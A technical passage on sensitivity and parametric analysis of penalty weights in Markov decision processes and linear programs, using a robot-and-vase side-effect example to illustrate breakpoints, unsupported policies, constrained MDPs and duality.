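Jansen, de Jong and colleagues (1997), in *Sensitivity analysis in linear programming*, describe the problems standard software causes here. They give separate calculations using bases, optimal values and the optimal partition (which identifies the variables that are positive in at least one optimal solution), and test all three on a large oil refinery model.

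*The Optimal Set and Optimal Partition Approach to Linear and Quadratic Programming* (Berkelaar, Roos and Terlaky, 1996) shows how widely solvers can disagree about these ranges. It compares five commercial packages on a small transport problem from Jansen's work, with three suppliers and three customers. One supplier had 6 units, and each package computed how far that figure could move. XMP gave 6 to 7, CPLEX and OSL gave 4 to 7, PC-PROG gave 4 and above, and LINDO gave 2 and above. LINDO's answer matched the full range over which the optimal value is linear, but its ranges for most of the other quantities were too narrow. Apart from one result that Berkelaar and colleagues attribute to a bug in OSL, the answers differed because the packages had found different optimal bases. The quantities varied were constraint limits, and λ appears in the constraint limits of the dual program, so packages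 can also disagree about the range for a penalty weight.

The documentation for GAMS, an optimisation modelling system, notes that different solvers will find different bases for one degenerate example, and therefore different ranges. In another example from the manual, CPLEX puts the lower end of a range at 8 and OSL puts it at 2, because OSL skips basis changes that it classes as uninteresting. A range from a solver that does this can be too wide.

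Dimény and Koltai (2020) write in *Supporting Operations Management Decisions with LP Parametric Analyses Using AIMMS* that most commercial solvers give only the basis range, even though managers usually need the linear piece. The question in *Sensitivity analysis of a linear program*, a tutorial for the modelling package JuMP, is how far an objective coefficient can change before a different solution becomes optimal. The answer is the solution range, and the basis range is a reliable substitute only if the solution isn't degenerate.

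### How estimation errors move a breakpoint

So far the rewards, penalties and transition probabilities have been exact, but in practice they are often guesses. The ends of the range are computed from the same guesses, although *Decision making under uncertainty* (2000) describes the customary view that a wide range makes it fairly safe to rely on the solution. Ho and colleagues warn that the solution of an MDP can be very sensitive to errors in its transition probabilities and rewards, particularly in reinforcement learning, where people fit the model to data.

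Suppose the true breakpoint for some action is λ* = ΔR/ΔC, and our estimates of ΔR and ΔC are off by e_R and e_C. Then

estimated breakpoint − λ* = (e_R − λ* e_C) / (ΔC + e_C).

The numerator is the error in the reduced cost at λ*, and the denominator is the estimated saving in penalty. So a given error moves the breakpoint most when the action barely changes the penalty.

Suppose the designer of version A assumes that the detour always misses the vase, but the robot actually clips it one time in ten, for a penalty of 5 instead of 1. The detour's total penalty then averages 2.4, not 2. Under the designer's model, going around is best for λ from 1 to 3, but the true range is about 1.11 to 2.5. At λ = 2.75, a robot that plans with the faulty model takes the detour and scores 6 − 6.6 = −0.6 on average. A robot that learns from the real environment stays in the hall.

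Errors in the penalty matter only when they favour one action over another. In an infinite-horizon discounted problem, adding the same amount to every action's penalty raises V_C equally in all states and leaves every ΔC unchanged. Side-effect penalties, however, can produce errors that favour some actions. The AUP penalty is a sum of absolute differences between estimated values, so random noise in those estimates raises the average penalty even where the true difference is zero. The penalty for doing nothing is zero by definition, so noise does not affect it. Noise therefore makes doing nothing look better than it is and tends to lower the weight at which the agent stops working.

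Errors in transition probabilities are harder to track, because these probabilities appear in the constraint matrix of the primal program. Istace, Derval and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analyzing changes in optimal variables in linear programming with uncertain parameters* that when the matrix varies with a parameter, the optimal value on each piece is a ratio of polynomials in that parameter rather than linear. A small error can then have a large effect. If an action leaves the agent where it is with probability p, and the agent repeats the action until it moves, the expected discounted number of attempts is 1/(1 − γp). With γ = 0.99, raising p from 0.90 to 0.95 increases that number from 9.2 to 16.8. If each attempt incurs a penalty of 1 and the agent could avoid all these penalties by giving up a fixed amount of reward, the breakpoint drops by 45%.

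### Nearly tied actions and a margin for error

If the room in version A also has a second detour, slightly slower and gentler than the first, with reward 5.9 and penalty 0.95, the original detour stops being optimal at λ = 2 instead of 3. This is because switching to the new route gives up 0.1 of reward and saves 0.05 of penalty. If the estimated penalty of the new route could be wrong by 0.02 either way, the breakpoint could be anywhere from 1.43 to 3.33. If it is 3.33, the new route is never optimal, because stopping in the hall already becomes optimal at λ = 3.

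This range is fragile, but it hardly matters which detour the robot takes, because their scores differ by at most 0.05 for any weight between 1 and 3. In version B at λ = 1.6, going through the vase scores 0.4 more than stopping. But if the designer has overestimated the reward of 10 by 0.5, the breakpoint moves from 1.67 to 1.58. This shift is far smaller than in the example with two detours, yet the robot now stays in the hall instead of reaching the goal as intended.

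The width of a range is therefore not a reliable measure of how serious an error would be. A designer also needs to know which action sets each limit and how different its totals are. Dimény and Koltai illustrate this with three small programs that have the same linear piece, with an upper end of 15 and an estimated limit of 14.5. Beyond 15, the slope of the value curve falls from 1.04 to 1.00 in one program and to 0.43 in another, while the third has no feasible solution.

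If we can bound the errors, we can shrink the range to allow for them. Suppose the rewards, penalties and transitions are exact, but the state values are estimates, with each V_R within η_R of the truth and each V_C within η_C. Then every reduced cost is correct to within

(1 + γ)(η_R + λ η_C),

since it contains one state value and a discounted average of others. The policy is certainly optimal at any λ where all the estimated reduced costs are at least this large. The bound grows with λ, because a larger weight magnifies any mistake about the penalty. Tan and Hartman cite earlier work by Hopp on a related question, which derived bounds on the smallest error in future state values that would change the current decision.

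For the detour in version A, the reduced cost is 4λ − 4 for going through the vase and 6 − 2λ for stopping. If both could be wrong by 0.5, the range in which the detour is certainly best shrinks from between 1 and 3 to between 1.125 and 2.75. The range shrinks twice as much at the upper end because stopping changes the total penalty by only 2, while going through the vase changes it by 4. For the same reason, the detour remains optimal under the largest error at λ = 5/3, where both reduced costs are 8/3, rather than at the middle of the range, λ = 2, where the smaller one is 2.

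A trained agent is also rarely exactly optimal. Istace and colleagues prove that the set of decisions within any fixed positive tolerance of the best score changes continuously with the parameter, even though the optimal decisions can jump at a breakpoint. In version A, if training stops once the agent is within 0.1 of the best score, it may either take the detour or stay in the hall at any weight from 2.95 to 3.05.

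## Following the optimal policy from zero weight to very large weight

At the upper end of a stability range, another action ties with one that the policy takes. We switch to that action and repeat the ratio test to find the next range. If we start at λ = 0 and continue until a range has no upper end, we get the optimal policy at every weight while solving the MDP only once.

### The parametric algorithm

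1. Solve the MDP at λ = 0 and keep an optimal policy π that fixes one action per state.
2. Compute V_R and V_C for π, and from them ΔR and ΔC for every action that π doesn't take.
3. Among the actions with ΔC > 0, find the smallest ratio ΔR/ΔC. This is the next breakpoint. If no action has ΔC > 0, stop, because π stays optimal however large λ becomes.
4. Switch to the action with the smallest ratio, leave every other state's action alone, and return to step 2.

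In version A of the vase example, this takes three rounds:

| Policy (hall, room) | Ratios for actions that save penalty | Next breakpoint | Switch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| go, through | stop 10/6, around 4/4 | 1 | "around" replaces "through" |
| go, around | stop 6/2 | 3 | "stop" replaces "go" |
| stop, around | none | none | finished |

At the breakpoint the two actions tie, so switching between them leaves the penalised value of every state unchanged, and therefore every reduced cost too. The reduced costs are all still nonnegative, so the new policy is also optimal at that weight. If several actions tie at once, step 3 may return the same breakpoint again, and we make several switches before λ increases. The algorithm can't return to an earlier policy, because each switch lowers V_C in the state where it happens and doesn't raise it in any other state.

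The method is older than most work on MDPs. In *Parametric Objective Function (Part 1)*, Saaty and Gass (1954) studied linear programs whose objective coefficients change linearly with one parameter. In *The computational algorithm for the parametric objective function*, Gass and Saaty (1955) then gave the full algorithm for finding all the solutions that arise as the relative weight on two objectives varies.

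Klee and Kleinschmidt (1990), in *Geometry of the Gass-Saaty Parametric Cost LP Algorithm*, write the combined objective as (1 − μ)f + μg, with μ running from 0 to 1. If f is the total reward and g is minus the total penalty, this is proportional to R − λC with λ = μ/(1 − μ). The breakpoints of version A, 1 and 3, become μ = 1/2 and μ = 3/4, and the unbounded range above 3 becomes the range from 3/4 to 1. At μ = 1, only the penalty counts, so the algorithm ends at a policy with the lowest possible total penalty and, among those, the highest total reward.

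Klee and Kleinschmidt also show that the general algorithm can cycle only if there is a special relationship between the two objectives, or between the objectives and the constraints. The shape of the feasible set is never the cause. In their example, each objective is a negative multiple of the other. In the penalised problem, the reward would then be exactly proportional to the penalty, and every policy would score zero at one weight. The version above avoids cycling even then, because it always keeps one action per state, including states that the agent never visits.

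Each round changes the action in one state, and so only one row of the matrix I − γP_π, which means that updating the earlier factorisation takes on the order of n² operations, compared with n³ for a new one. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) prove in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* that changing one action at a time is enough for almost all rewards and transition probabilities, provided that runs can start in any state, because neighbouring corners of the set of achievable totals then differ in a single state's action. An exception would be a building with two identical vase rooms, where the robot changes its behaviour in both at λ = 1.

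### Intersecting the lines of known policies

The parametric algorithm needs the transition probabilities. If we have only a solver that takes a weight and returns an optimal policy with its two totals, we can use the fact that each policy's score is a straight line in λ.

We find the optimal policies at a low weight and a high weight, then solve again at the weight where those two policies score equally. If no policy scores higher there, that weight is a breakpoint, and one of the two policies is optimal at every weight between the low and high ones. Otherwise, the solver has found a new policy, and we repeat the procedure on each side of that weight.

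In version A, we start by solving at λ = 0 and λ = 10. The robot goes through the vase at λ = 0 and stops at λ = 10. The score lines for these two policies, 10 − 6λ and 0, cross at λ = 5/3, where the solver returns the detour with a score of 2⅔. The detour's line crosses the other two at λ = 1 and λ = 3. Solving at those weights finds nothing better, so both are breakpoints, and the method finishes after five calls. In version B, solving at λ = 5/3 finds no score above 0, so three calls are enough to prove that the robot never takes the detour. The method compares only total scores from the start, so it misses the policy change at λ = 7/4 in the room that the robot doesn't enter.

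*A Survey of Exact and Approximation Algorithms for Linear-Parametric Optimization Problems* (Nemesch, Ruzika and colleagues, 2025) traces this method to Eisner and Severance, who were dividing up records in shared databases. Researchers in multi-objective optimisation invented it independently and call it the dichotomic approach. If covering all the weights takes B policies, the method needs between 2B − 1 and 3B − 2 calls to the solver. Calls beyond 2B − 1 occur when the solver returns a policy that is optimal only at the weight it was given.

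Planners for multi-objective MDPs use a similar method, optimistic linear support, which next tries the weight where the known policies might be improved most. The value curve of version A is convex, so after the solves at 0, 10 and 5/3, it can't rise above the straight lines joining its three known points. The known policies can therefore be improved by at most 1.6 at λ = 1 and at most 2.24 at λ = 3, so the planner would try 3 first. If both bounds were negligible, it could stop without finding the remaining breakpoints exactly.

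A fixed grid of weights gives no such guidance. A designer who tries 0.5, 5 and 50 in version A sees the robot smash the vase at 0.5 and stay still at 5 and 50, as in version B, and may conclude that no weight produces the detour. Istace and colleagues warn that sampling can miss such changes or smooth them over. Solving for the optimal policy at the weight where the lines for the 0.5 and 5 policies cross would reveal the detour immediately.

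The test at each crossing is less reliable when the solver is reinforcement learning, because a policy that seems no better may just be badly trained. Nemesch and colleagues describe a variant by Bazgan and others for solvers guaranteed to come within a fixed factor of the best cost. The variant stops dividing an interval once the known policies are close enough to optimal throughout it. Ordinary deep reinforcement learning has no such guarantee.

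### Total reward and total penalty never rise

The convexity of the value curve already implied that the optimal policy's total penalty never rises with λ. A direct proof covers the total reward as well. Take two weights λ₁ < λ₂, and let π₁ and π₂ be optimal policies at these weights, with totals R₁, C₁ and R₂, C₂. Since π₁ is optimal at λ₁ and π₂ at λ₂,

R₁ − λ₁C₁ ≥ R₂ − λ₁C₂

R₂ − λ₂C₂ ≥ R₁ − λ₂C₁.

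When we add these inequalities, the rewards cancel and leave

(λ₂ − λ₁)(C₁ − C₂) ≥ 0,

so C₂ ≤ C₁. The inequality for λ₁ then gives R₁ − R₂ ≥ λ₁(C₁ − C₂) ≥ 0, so the total reward can't rise either.

The same two inequalities limit the price of the change. If the penalties differ, then

λ₁ ≤ (R₁ − R₂)/(C₁ − C₂) ≤ λ₂.

In version A, for example, the switch between λ = 0.5 and λ = 2 has a price of 1.

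Nothing in the proof depends on states, actions or discounting. It holds for any fixed set of policies, such as those that a particular neural network can represent, as long as π₁ and π₂ are the best in that set. This makes it a cheap check on training. Suppose that agents trained at weights 2 and 4 have total penalties of 3 and 3.5. The penalty has risen, so at least one agent isn't optimal. If their scores fall short of the best possible by ε₁ and ε₂, repeating the addition gives

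ε₁ + ε₂ ≥ (λ₂ − λ₁)(C₂ − C₁) = 2 × 0.5 = 1.

Although the totals have to fall, part of a penalty can still grow. Suppose the penalty in version A counts both breakage and noise. Going through the vase might incur 5 for breakage and 1 for noise, while the detour incurs 2, all for noise. When λ passes 1, the optimal policy switches to the detour, and the total penalty drops from 6 to 2 while the noise penalty rises from 1 to 2.

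### A policy is optimal on one interval, but an action can return

If a policy is optimal at two values of the penalty weight λ, it is also optimal at every value between them. At an intermediate value, each policy's score is a weighted average of its scores at the two ends, with the same averaging weights for every policy. If no other policy scores higher at either end, none can score higher in between. So once a policy stops being optimal as λ rises, it never becomes optimal again. The only complication is that a solver might alternate between two exactly tied policies as λ rises, but both are optimal throughout.

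This argument holds only if the score is linear in the weight. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (Marthe, Bounan and colleagues, 2025) varies a risk parameter β and maximises (1/β) log E[exp(β × total reward)], which is not linear in β and gives bad outcomes more influence as β becomes more negative. Here the same policy may be optimal on several separate intervals. A single division no longer finds the next breakpoint, so the paper's algorithm approaches it in steps short enough to guarantee not passing it. In one test, this took up to 15 times fewer evaluations than a regular grid of the same accuracy.

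Even with linear weights, a single action can stop being optimal and later become optimal again. Suppose the robot starts outside a building. It can take an outside route to the goal, with totals (6, 2), or enter a room for free. In the room, it can either go through the vase to the goal, with totals (10, 6), or sit still, with totals (0, 0). These are the same three outcomes as in version A, but entering the room is now the first step towards both the roughest outcome and the idlest. The parametric algorithm gives:

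| Range of λ | At the start | In the room | Totals from the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 1 | enter | through | (10, 6) |
| 1 to 5/3 | outside | through | (6, 2) |
| 5/3 to 3 | outside | sit | (6, 2) |
| 3 and above | enter | sit | (0, 0) |

Entering the room is optimal when λ is below 1 or above 3, but not in between. The value of entering is the larger of 10 − 6λ and 0, which is a convex curve with a kink at λ = 5/3. The value of the outside route is the straight line 6 − 2λ. A straight line can cross a convex curve twice, and this one does so at λ = 1 and λ = 3. In a larger problem, both choices may lead to further decisions, and the two value curves may then cross many times.

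A designer who counts how often the robot enters the room would therefore see the count drop to zero and later recover as the weight increases. This alone doesn't mean training has failed. The total penalty, which falls from 6 to 2 to 0, is a better check.

It also matters to anyone who must choose which first actions to keep available before choosing the weight. In an example from *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning*, a planner has to reserve departure bays before learning how customers weigh two criteria. Each of four bays leads to two of the four outcomes that could be best, so reserving a suitable pair of bays is enough. The paper proves that finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-complete even with two criteria, which means no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP. For the robot, keeping only the entrance would preserve the best outcomes at both extremes but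 lose the one between them.

Peter Whittle's work on restless bandits, from 1988, includes a condition that excludes such reversals. A restless bandit is a collection of projects, such as machines that need inspecting, of which only a few can receive attention at any time. Every project has an active and a passive action in each state, and its state may change even when nobody attends to it. Charging a price λ for each active step turns each project into its own penalised MDP, with c = 1 for the active action and c = 0 for the passive one. (Whittle described this as a subsidy for passivity, which amounts to the same thing.)

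A project is indexable if, as λ rises, the optimal action in each state can switch from active to passive but never back. Each state then has a single value of λ, called its Whittle index, at which the two actions are equally good. A widely used rule is to activate the projects with the highest indices.

The robot's problem becomes a project of this kind if, at the start, entering the room is the passive action and taking the outside route is the active one. The outside route then takes two units of work and going through the vase takes six, with a heavy loss for quitting partway. The best first action is passive when λ is below 1, active when λ is between 1 and 3, and passive again when λ is above 3. The project therefore isn't indexable, even though its total work never increases with λ.

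### How many breakpoints there can be

An problem with n states and m actions in each state has mⁿ policies that fix one action per state. The parametric algorithm never returns to a policy, so there are at most mⁿ − 1 breakpoints. This bound is usually far too high. If no state ever returned to an action it had dropped, each state could switch at most m − 1 times. There would then be at most n(m − 1) breakpoints, or 300 for the grid of 100 cells with four actions in each. An indexable project with n states has at most n breakpoints.

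Small whole-number penalties also limit the number of breakpoints. Carstensen observes in *Complexity of Some Parametric Integer and Network Programming Problems* that successive pieces of the value curve have different slopes, so there can't be more pieces than possible slopes. If a task involves no chance or discounting and its penalties are whole numbers, the total penalty falls by at least 1 at every breakpoint that changes the totals. The number of these breakpoints therefore can't exceed the total penalty at λ = 0, which is 6 in version A.

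The number of values the total reward can take similarly limits the number of breakpoints, because the total reward also falls at each such breakpoint above zero. If the agent gets a reward of 1 only for reaching the goal, the total reward is either 1 or 0, so there is at most one breakpoint above zero. Below it, the agent takes the route to the goal with the least penalty, and above it, the agent doesn't go to the goal. The size of a positive weight therefore affects whether the agent does the task but not how carefully. Discounting or chance removes this limit, because the total reward can then take many values.

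For linear programs in general, the number of different solutions needed to cover all parameter values can grow exponentially with the number of variables. The classic source is Murty's *Computational complexity of parametric linear programming* (1980). Nemesch and colleagues report that Murty constructed programs with n variables and n/2 constraints that need 2^(n/2) solutions, which is about a million for 40 variables.

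Carstensen's example assigns n jobs to two machines, with costs that depend on a parameter for how busy the shop is. Each of the 2ⁿ assignments is optimal over a parameter range of width 1. The costs grow exponentially with the number of jobs, which Carstensen notes is generally unavoidable.

Neither example is an MDP, but shortest-path problems are closer to one. If actions have certain outcomes and there is no discounting, the penalised problem amounts to finding a shortest path on a map where each step has length λc − r, provided no loop has negative total length. According to Nemesch and colleagues, Carstensen proved that the number of breakpoints can grow as fast as n to the power of a constant times log n, where n is the number of places on the map. This is faster than any polynomial but slower than exponential growth. An upper bound attributed to Gusfield has the same form. Using base-2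 logarithms and ignoring a constant in the exponent, Gusfield's bound for 100 places is roughly 10¹³, compared with the grid's 10⁶⁰ policies.

Flat maps, where paths cross only at junctions, can show the same kind of growth. Gajjar and Radhakrishnan constructed such maps in *Parametric Shortest Paths in Planar Graphs* (2018), disproving Nikolova's conjecture that flat maps are easier. Their construction replaces each road of a tangled map with a chain of short roads that together have the same length.

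Deterministic tasks are a special case of MDPs, so no algorithm that lists every breakpoint can be fast on all MDPs. But these examples need carefully chosen numbers. If every step has a penalty of 0 or 1, a path that never revisits a place has a total penalty of at most n − 1, so there are at most n − 1 breakpoints from a given start. Klee and Kleinschmidt cite several proofs that the Gass–Saaty algorithm takes a polynomial number of steps on average, under reasonable assumptions about random data. Even when the exact list is long, many of its policies may have almost the same score. For problems with non-negative costs, the variant by Bazgan and others finds a polynomial-size set of policies that includes a nearly optimal one for every weight.

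### Several penalties with separate weights

If a designer gives different kinds of harm separate weights λ₁, λ₂ and so on, a policy's score becomes R − λ₁C₁ − λ₂C₂ − …, where Cᵢ is now the total penalty of kind i. Each policy's stability range is then a convex region with flat sides (a polyhedron), defined by one linear inequality for each rival policy. Together these regions cover the whole space of weights and meet along their boundaries. *Parametric Objective Function (Part 2)* (Gass and Saaty, 1955) outlines this extension, concentrating on two parameters. *Multiparametric Linear Programming* assigns such a region to each optimal basis.

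To see this in version A, split the penalty into disturbance, with weight λ₁, and breakage, with weight λ₂. Opening the door and taking the detour each count as 1 of disturbance, while smashing the vase counts as 5 of breakage:

| Policy | Score | Where it is optimal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| through | 10 − λ₁ − 5λ₂ | 5λ₂ ≤ 4 + λ₁ and λ₁ + 5λ₂ ≤ 10 |
| around | 6 − 2λ₁ | 5λ₂ ≥ 4 + λ₁ and λ₁ ≤ 3 |
| stop | 0 | λ₁ ≥ 3 and λ₁ + 5λ₂ ≥ 10 |

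The three regions meet at λ₁ = 3, λ₂ = 1.4. A single weight corresponds to the diagonal λ₁ = λ₂, which crosses the boundaries at the familiar values of 1 and 3. If λ₁ is instead fixed at 1, the robot takes the detour for every λ₂ of 1 or more, because the detour breaks nothing. In the original version, a weight above 3 stopped the robot only because it also applied to harmless disturbance.

Raising one weight while holding the others fixed can't raise the penalty it multiplies. The earlier argument proves this if we treat the reward minus the other weighted penalties as a new reward. But the other penalties and the task reward can rise or fall. With λ₂ fixed at 1.2, the robot takes the detour when λ₁ is below 2, smashes the vase when λ₁ is between 2 and 4, and stops when λ₁ is above 4. Its disturbance falls from 2 to 1 to 0. But a designer who raises λ₁ from 1 to 3 to make the robot less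 disruptive ends up with a broken vase, and the task reward rises from 6 to 10.

To draw such a map for a larger problem, most of the two-weight algorithms that Nemesch and colleagues review start with one policy and search for the edges of its region. Along any straight line through the space of weights, the problem has only one parameter, so the intersection method finds where the line leaves the region and which policy is optimal just beyond that point. The algorithm repeats this for each new policy until it has found every region. Li and colleagues instead move directly between policies that differ in the action taken in one state, and their method also works with more than two objectives. For a policy on the boundary of the achievable totals, they evaluate all the policies that differ from it in this way, use the results to work out which faces of the boundary meet there, and continue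 from the new corners. The method solves an MDP only once, but it takes one round for each corner.

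## Policies that no weight selects

As the penalty weight increases in version B of the vase example, the optimal policy switches from smashing the vase to stopping in the hall. No weight makes the detour optimal, even though the detour may well be what the designer wanted. To see why, we can plot each policy as a point, with its total penalty on the horizontal axis and its total reward on the vertical axis.

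### The upper edge of the plot

All policies with the same score s lie on the line R = s + λC, which has slope λ. Finding the optimal policy is like holding a ruler at that slope above all the points and lowering it until it touches one. A higher λ makes the ruler steeper, so it touches a point further to the left.

The ruler can touch only the upper edge of the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the points. It normally rests on one corner, but at a breakpoint it lies along a whole side and touches both of its corners. In version A, the upper edge runs from stop (penalty 0, reward 0) to the detour (penalty 2, reward 6), then to through (penalty 6, reward 10). The two sides have slopes 3 and 1, which are the breakpoints.

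In version B, the detour earns only 3. The line from stop to through has slope 5/3, so at the detour's penalty of 2 its height is 10/3, which is 1/3 above the detour. A ruler lowered from above therefore hits stop or through before the detour, whatever its slope. This means no λ makes the detour optimal, so it is called an unsupported policy, while stop and through are supported.

An unsupported policy can still be a sensible choice. The detour in version B, for example, is the only single plan that earns at least 3 for a penalty of at most 2. *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* (TurnTrout, 2020) gives an example of an option that is worse than its alternative: tending a garden for $15 when mowing a lawn takes the same hour and pays $20. (TurnTrout is Alex Turner, who led the work on AUP.) The post also proves that any plan selected by some weight is the best plan under some limit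 on the penalty. The converse is false, because the detour is the best single plan for any limit from 2 up to 6, but no weight selects it.

### Constrained MDPs and their dual

A constrained MDP sets a limit d on C(π) directly, which adds one inequality to the linear program. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) cites Eitan Altman's theorem that if any policy meets the limit, some optimal policy depends only on the current state. That policy may have to randomise its choice of action.

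To connect the budget to a weight, define the Lagrangian

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ [C(π) − d], with λ ≥ 0.

If a policy stays within the budget, the bracket is zero or negative, so its reward is at most L(π, λ). The maximum of L over all policies is therefore an upper bound on what any policy can earn within the budget. This bound equals the optimal value of the penalised problem plus λd. The dual problem is to find the weight λ* that makes the bound as low as possible. For the two cases that the rest of this section uses, the bounds are:

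| Problem | Range of λ | Upper bound on the reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version A, budget 4 | 0 to 1 | 10 − 2λ |
| | 1 to 3 | 6 + 2λ |
| | 3 and above | 4λ |
| Version B, budget 2 | 0 to 5/3 | 10 − 4λ |
| | 5/3 and above | 2λ |

The lowest bound is 8 in version A, at λ* = 1, and 10/3 in version B, at λ* = 5/3. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest bound and the best reward within the budget.

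For finite problems, the gap is zero by the strong duality of linear programs. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves the same for continuous states and actions, provided that rewards are bounded and some policy stays strictly within the budget. The proof takes the best policies for two budgets and averages their occupancy measures. The result is the occupancy measure of some policy, which has the average penalty and the average reward. The best reward is therefore a concave function of the budget, so the gap is zero. *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (Altman) shows that there is also no gap for total costs, under suitable conditions.

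Neural networks can't represent every policy exactly, but Paternain and colleagues show that this has little effect if the network is flexible enough. If the network can match any policy's action probabilities to within ε, the occupancy measure, scaled to sum to 1, changes by at most ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε when γ = 0.99.

A gap can open when the agent plans for the worst case over a range of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a positive gap, in which the penalised optimum jumps from one extreme policy to the other at a critical weight. The worst case for the reward can differ from the worst case for the penalty, so a single occupancy measure no longer determines both totals. The gap in this example closes when the range of probabilities shrinks to a single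 value.

The critical weight λ* is also the rate at which the best achievable reward rises with the budget. In version A with a budget of 4, allowing one more unit of penalty raises that reward by one unit. If the budget is exactly 2, any λ strictly between 1 and 3 solves the dual, and the detour is the only optimal behaviour in the penalised problem. For every other budget strictly between 0 and 6, the constrained optimum lies partway along a side of the hull, and no policy that fixes one action per state reaches it.

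### Mixing two tied policies

Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, show how to reach such a point when the budget applies to a long-run average. They take the lowest weight at which the optimal policy's penalty is at or below the budget. If no deterministic policy that is optimal at that weight meets the budget exactly, there are two optimal ones, one with a penalty above the budget and one with a penalty below it. Choosing between them with a biased coin gives a policy that is optimal within the budget.

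In the vase example, the robot can toss the coin once, at the start. If the tied policies have penalties C₁ > d > C₂, it should follow the first with probability

q = (d − C₂)/(C₁ − C₂).

In version A with a budget of 4, q is (4 − 2)/(6 − 2) = 1/2. The robot smashes the vase half the time and takes the detour otherwise, for an average reward of 8. In version B with a budget of 2, q is 2/6 = 1/3. The robot smashes the vase a third of the time and stops in the hall otherwise, for an average reward of 10/3. Both rewards equal the dual bounds, so no policy within the same budget can earn a higher average reward.

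Beutler and Ross toss their coin at every step, and warn that penalties then don't average in proportion to q. They add that a mixture can score lower than both policies it combines, unless both choose a best action in every state. In version B, "stop, around" and "go, through" both score 0 from the hall at λ = 5/3. Suppose the robot follows "go, through" with probability 1/3, tossing the coin again in each state. It enters the room a third of the time and smashes the vase in a third of those cases. Its average reward is 16/9 and its average penalty is 10/9, for a score of −2/27. The score is below 0 because the mixture includes "around", which isn't a best action in the room at that weight.

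Randomising in one state is enough, as Beutler and Ross note at the end of their paper. The budget adds one constraint to the n flow equations, so a corner of the linear program can have n + 1 non-zero variables, one more than a deterministic policy needs. For long-run averages with K budgets, *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that the agent never has to randomise in more than K states. With one budget, it doesn't have to randomise at all, because a fixed rotation is also optimal. If version A repeats every day, the robot can smash a vase on even days and take the detour on odd ones. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* shows that in discounted problems, some optimal policy stops randomising after a certain step.

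In an ordinary MDP, one policy is optimal from every starting state. Adding a budget also removes this guarantee. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) proves this with a two-state example, and it also happens in the vase example. In version A with a budget of 4, the best action in the room depends on where the robot started. It should smash the vase with probability 1/2 if it started in the hall and 3/4 if it started in the room, because a robot that starts in the room hasn't used any of the budget on the door.

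Many designers won't want a randomising agent. The blog post points out that when a website's content or a self-driving car's actions are chosen at random, it is hard to explain the outcome or hold anyone accountable for it. But ruling out randomisation makes the problem much harder. The post proves that checking whether any deterministic policy meets several constraints is NP-hard, because the constraints can encode whether some route visits every place exactly once. Finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even with a single budget. If an agent moves through a corridor of rooms, each offering some reward for some penalty, deciding which offers to take is the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items under a weight limit. The duality gap also returns. In version B with a budget of 2, the best deterministic policy earns 3, while the dual bound is still 10/3.

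### Average budgets and irreversible harm

The optimal policy for version B with a budget of 2 breaks the vase in a third of all runs. The detour never breaks it and has the same average penalty of 2, but earns 1/3 less. Because the budget limits the average penalty, a certain penalty of 2 counts the same as a one-in-three chance of 6, so the slightly higher reward makes the policy that sometimes breaks the vase optimal.

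That may be reasonable if the penalty is a repair bill. If nobody can replace the vase, though, and the robot works in the same house every day, the vase has a 13% chance of surviving five runs. (Tossing a coin between stopping and smashing would be an odd way to look after anything valuable.)

Giving breakage its own budget of zero would fix this case. The robot could then never go through the vase, and with a budget of 2 for everything else, the detour would be optimal with a reward of 3. But the designer has to know in advance which outcomes are irreversible, and a side-effect penalty such as AUP exists because the designer can't list them.

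Another approach is to limit the penalty in each run instead of the average, by adding the amount of penalty still allowed, z, to the state. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes a version by Sootla and others in which the agent receives its normal reward while z ≥ 0 and minus infinity once z < 0. In version B with a limit of 2, the robot enters the room with z = 1. Going through the vase would take z to −4, while the detour takes it to 0, so the detour is optimal. The enlarged problem is an ordinary MDP, but its penalty is no longer proportional to the total accumulated in the run, so its optimal policy can be one that no λ selects.

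The same device allows limits between these two extremes. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) tracks accumulated cost in the state and reduces the reward when the agent breaks the constraint. It covers average budgets, limits on the probability of exceeding a budget, and limits on the average cost in the worst fraction of runs (the conditional value at risk, or CVaR). For example, suppose that in version B the robot's cost may exceed 2 in at most 10% of runs. Its best policy is to take the detour 90% of the time and smash the vase otherwise, for an average reward of 3.7. This policy breaks far fewer vases and earns more reward than the best policy under an average budget of 2, because the limit ignores how far the bad runs exceed 2.

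### Why knowing the critical weight is not enough

Training an agent with weight λ* does not reliably produce the intended average penalty. In version A with a budget of 4, λ* is 1. At that weight, going through the vase, taking the detour and every mixture of the two all score 4. A solver can return any of them, and typically returns one of the two deterministic policies. Below λ* the total penalty is 6, and above it the total penalty is 2 (0 in version B), so no weight reliably produces an average penalty of 4 in version A or 2 in version B.

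Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove that every optimal policy for the constrained problem is also optimal for the penalised problem at λ*, but many other policies may be optimal there too. In their example, an agent moves between a base and two sites. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site, and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. From a site it can stay or return to base, and from the base it must go to one of the sites. The agent solves the problem by choosing between its two available actions with equal probability.

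Suppose that instead of facing the two requirements, the agent earns rewards of λ₁ and λ₂ for time at the two sites and 1 for time at the base. If both weights are below 1, the agent spends as much time as it can at the base, which is half. If either weight is above 1, the agent stays forever at the site with the larger weight. If both weights equal 1, which is the dual solution, every policy is optimal, so the correct weights don't determine what the agent should do.

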